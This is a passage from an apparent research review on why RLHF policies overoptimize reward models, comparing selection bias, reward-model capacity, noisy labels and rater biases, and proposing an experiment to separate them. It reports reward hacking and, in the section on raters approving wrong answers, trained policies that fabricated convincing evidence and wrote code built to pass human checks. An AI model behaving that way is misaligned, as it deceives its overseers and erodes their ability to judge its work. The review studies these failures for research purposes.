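If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the predicted gain is real, however far optimization goes. Noise of this kind makes quality rise more slowly than the score but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in slope between score and quality to noise, and most of $\beta$ to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. They infer this from the shape of the curves and didn't train a reward model on the optimized policy's outputs to see whether $\beta$ would shrink.

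They did vary several other things:

| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Larger reward model, same labels | $\beta$ fell smoothly; in reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed |
| More labels from the starting policy | Gold scores rose and overoptimization shrank, but with no clean formula |
| Fewer than about 2,000 labels | Reward models of every size did little better than chance |
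| Four passes over the same labels | No change, whereas four times as many labels helped substantially |
| Policy of 6 billion parameters | Smaller gains, but a peak at almost the same KL divergence and almost the same gap |
| KL penalty | Same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier |

Overoptimization shrank when the reward model was larger or had more labels, even though every label still came from the starting policy. So selection alone can't explain overoptimization, but a larger reward model may help because it extrapolates better to unlabelled responses. In that case, labels on those responses would have helped too. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the model and the number of labels but not the source of the outputs, so their results can't show how much of the gap each of the three explains.

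They also calculated what their formula would imply for iterated RLHF. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would reach 2.4 times the gold score of one round. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Relabelling doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so the loss from noise would remain. Real gains may run out sooner. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, they levelled off after three rounds, although that experiment restarted the policy each time.

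### How later work has changed the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality, that curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ curve, fit about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is weak evidence about its cause.

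Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimized by best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 responses, and by reweighting those responses to imitate KL-penalised training, but they didn't train any policies.

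The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which logarithmic formula is right. The pattern persisted when 33.6% of the labels were randomly reversed.

They derived the formula from a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the proportion of responses that could answer a given prompt, the average gain can't exceed

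$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

When $p = 1$ and KL is not the limiting factor, increasing the number of labels 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this ceiling by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

This slow growth suggests that more labels on earlier policies' responses are a poor substitute for labels on the kinds of response that lack them. But the theory assumes that a label on one response gives no information about the quality of an unlabelled one, which overstates the harm from missing labels. In the experiment, every response came from one fixed policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive label collection for future work. They also added labels by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so some of the improvement may be due to more varied prompts.

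### Limited capacity and noisy labels

The first alternative explanation for overoptimization is the reward model's limited capacity. Reward model size affects $\beta$, and Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the size of their reward model raised its held-out accuracy by about 1.8%, compared with 1.1% for doubling its labels. Among models trained with DPO and related methods, smaller ones relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated.

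Capacity made less difference in the simulated robotics experiments in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which varied several possible causes one at a time. Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on up to 52,326 comparisons of robot movements, then trained policies against those models.

| Task | Reward model's held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
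|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, so the new policy carried the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. A few labelled examples of a spoon behind the head would probably have corrected this. Larger reward models didn't reliably lead to better policies.

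Noisy labels made the policies much worse, while held-out accuracy stayed high. On the training data, reward models trained with noise were closer to the true reward than those trained without it, but they were further from the true reward in the situations that the new policies reached. In these tasks, noise did harm where labels were missing, so its effect can't be counted separately from that of the missing labels.

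One type of noise that Tien and colleagues studied was really a kind of selection, in which a simulated rater skipped every pair where both movements were poor. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on held-out pairs as one trained with perfect labels, but it produced a far worse policy.

Language reward models tolerate random label errors fairly well on benchmarks. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of labels at random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that moderate rates of reversed labels had little effect, except that the reward models became less confident. If a quarter of labels are reversed at random, a 95% preference appears in the data as 72.5%. The preferred response still gets the higher reward, but the difference in reward shrinks to a third. A KL penalty with the same coefficient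 would then restrain the policy three times as strongly. Given what happened to the robots, though, good benchmark accuracy is weak evidence about the policy that training will produce.

Mistakes in real data are also spread unevenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public preference datasets range from slight to nearly 50%, and notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

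The pattern of mistakes can matter more than their number. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies automatic checkers that accept some wrong answers. Training makes a wrong answer more common if the checker accepts it on many prompts, but tends to suppress it if the checker accepts it on only a few, because the policy loses reward when it gives that answer on other prompts. By analogy, human labelling mistakes that consistently favour one fault should do more harm than a larger number of scattered mistakes.

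### Biases already in the comparisons

A reward model can misjudge even the kinds of responses that the old policy often wrote. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a proxy may have large errors near the starting policy, which optimization can exploit without moving far from it. For instance, if people tend to choose longer answers, a reward model can learn to favour length from responses typical of the old policy.

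In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

They then used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature and leaving the rest roughly the same. Three people judged each pair of original and rewritten answers. Averaged over the five features, the preferences of reward models and model judges conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices but at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices.

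Not all of these results count against selection bias. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average, while the reward models liked them. New labels on the outputs of a policy that had begun to exaggerate would reveal that dislike, so selection bias accounts for this part of the error. People evidently like lists, however, since the reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. If lists don't make answers better, the error comes from the raters' taste, and labels on new outputs would repeat it.

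Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer exaggerates a feature such as jargon. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, about a sixth. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery, where the correction went too far. This retraining resembles labelling the outputs of a policy that exaggerates these features, but nobody judged the new pairs, and they increased the number of labels as well as changing their source.

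### Raters who approve wrong answers

Selection can't explain the gap when people prefer the wrong answer even after seeing it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). For questions about long passages, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a language model's answer was right. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF without telling the raters which were which.

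| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers hardly changed in any of the three settings. Raters didn't put in less effort after RLHF, and on the programming problems they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests. The trained policy had learned to give consistent arguments with convincing but invented evidence, and to write tangled code that passed the tests people were likely to try.

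Fresh labels from these raters wouldn't fix the problem and could make it worse. The raters rejected most wrong answers to the passage questions before RLHF but approved about two-thirds of them afterwards, so more of their labels would train a reward model more strongly to score those answers as right. With the general reward model, even a replacement reward model that matched the raters perfectly would have shown a 9.4-point improvement in the policy that hadn't happened.

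Selected training data can't explain the programming result, because the reward came from a fixed rule rather than a reward model. The rule checked whether code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. When the reward was true correctness instead, the policy improved and misled people far less often. The policies had 7 billion parameters and the raters were short of time, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems. Still, Wen and colleagues show that approval and quality can diverge even without a shortage of labels on the new outputs.

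### Reading the remedies as evidence

Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimization as a type of distribution shift, but the gains from their reweighted reward model don't show how much of it selection bias explains. Their weights were almost equal, and most of the gain came from changing the reference for the KL penalty. Ensembles of reward models also helped, without any new labels. They mainly average out random errors, which tend to be largest on unfamiliar responses, so their benefit overlaps with what fresh labels would provide.

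Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's outputs during training is the closest thing to a direct test. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) did this in *D2PO* and tried to keep the number of labels equal across methods. Their method starts with 1,600 labels on initial outputs and adds between 1,000 and 4,000 fresh ones. The comparison methods used the same total. DPO and the methods with a fixed reward model labeled only initial outputs, while another method collected as many fresh labels as D2PO but trained the policy on them without a reward model. A formula supplied the true reward in three small writing tasks and one arithmetic task.

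Methods that used fresh labels did much better. A fixed reward model trained on 50,000 old labels lost accuracy in most tasks as the policy changed, sometimes falling to about 50%, which is chance. A reward model updated with fresh labels stayed well above chance with far fewer labels. On general chat prompts, with a public reward model supplying the labels, updating helped earlier in training but by less.

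The difference can't be attributed entirely to where the labels came from. D2PO usually requested labels for the pairs of responses that the reward model scored most similarly, although choosing pairs at random generally worked about as well. It also trained the policy directly on the new labels and updated the policy a different number of times. Most of the tasks used a language model with only 125 million parameters. Singhal and colleagues evaluated the fixed and updated reward models mainly by accuracy, which doesn't measure the gap between score and quality.

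### What range the evidence allows

No study isolates how much of a trained language model's overoptimization comes from selection bias. A few come close enough to suggest a range, though they measure different things.

The clearest estimate comes from Razin and colleagues, who tested a policy before any reinforcement learning. Replacing other models' responses with the policy's own in the training pairs cut the reward model's error rate on pairs of the policy's responses from 41.3% to 34.0%. By that measure, selection explains about 18% of the errors. The share could well be larger after reinforcement learning, which changes the policy and favors responses that the reward model overrates.

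Meta's records for its AI characters show a higher figure with human labels. Adding a new batch to the training data removed between 32% and 38% of the reward model's errors on that batch. Some of the remaining errors were disagreements among people that no reward model could predict, so the share of avoidable errors removed was higher still. But each batch also added labels and new prompts, which may account for some of the reduction.

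The experiment by Wolf and colleagues suggests that the bias explains an even larger share of overoptimization, because labeling the latest outputs instead, with the same number of labels, was enough to prevent the collapse in the gold score. However, the reward models were tiny, the labels were few and the KL penalty was very weak, all of which leave more overoptimization for labels on the latest outputs to correct.

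Selection bias seems to explain between a fifth and nearly all of the overoptimization in experiments with a gold reward model. The low estimate is for a policy that stays close to its starting point, and the high estimate is for one that moves far from it, with a small reward model trained on few labels.

Neither end of the range applies directly to systems trained on human labels. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. Gold-model experiments treat the labeller as always right, so their results leave out the effect of raters accepting convincing wrong answers. This makes selection bias's share of overoptimization look larger than it would be with human raters. Researchers also usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, as Coste and colleagues note, so they choose how limited the proxy's capacity is relative to the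 gold model's.

In real systems, the bias could explain anywhere from almost none of the gap to most of it. Its share should be small for tasks where raters can't recognise a wrong answer, and large where anyone can see that a response is bad but nobody has labelled one like it.

### The experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would independently vary the source of the labelled outputs, the number of labels and the size of the reward model. Researchers could first train a policy against an ordinary reward model and freeze copies at, say, 2, 10 and 50 nats. For each copy, a gold model would then label two sets of fresh pairs on the same prompts. One set would pair the starting policy's responses with each other, and the other would pair the frozen policy's responses with the starting policy's.

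The researchers would then train new reward models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs of each kind, using three sizes of network. That makes 18 combinations for each frozen policy, or 90 reward models with five random seeds. For every combination, they would compare the gain that the reward model predicts with the gain that the gold model measures. The main causes should leave different patterns:

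| Cause of the gap | More labels on old outputs | Larger reward model | Same number of labels on new outputs | More careful raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model too simple | No help | Helps | Helps | No help |
| Few labels on unfamiliar responses | Helps slowly | Uncertain | Helps | Helps a little |
| Chance errors of the original reward model | Gone after any retraining | Gone after any retraining | Gone after any retraining | Gone after any retraining |
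| Mistakes that raters share | No help | No help | No help | Helps |

Filling in the last column would require human raters. The researchers could repeat part of the experiment on tasks with known answers, such as the passage questions, and collect one set of labels from hurried raters and another from experts with no time limit. Checking the frozen policy's answers against the known ones on 2,500 questions would measure its accuracy to within about 1 percentage point.

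A second stage would train new policies against each reward model, from the same starting point and with the same KL limits. This would help because a reward model can score a frozen policy's outputs accurately and still train the next policy badly, as the straight line does when each round moves the policy too far. Apart from the expert labels, the main expense of both stages would be computing time, since gold labels cost almost nothing.
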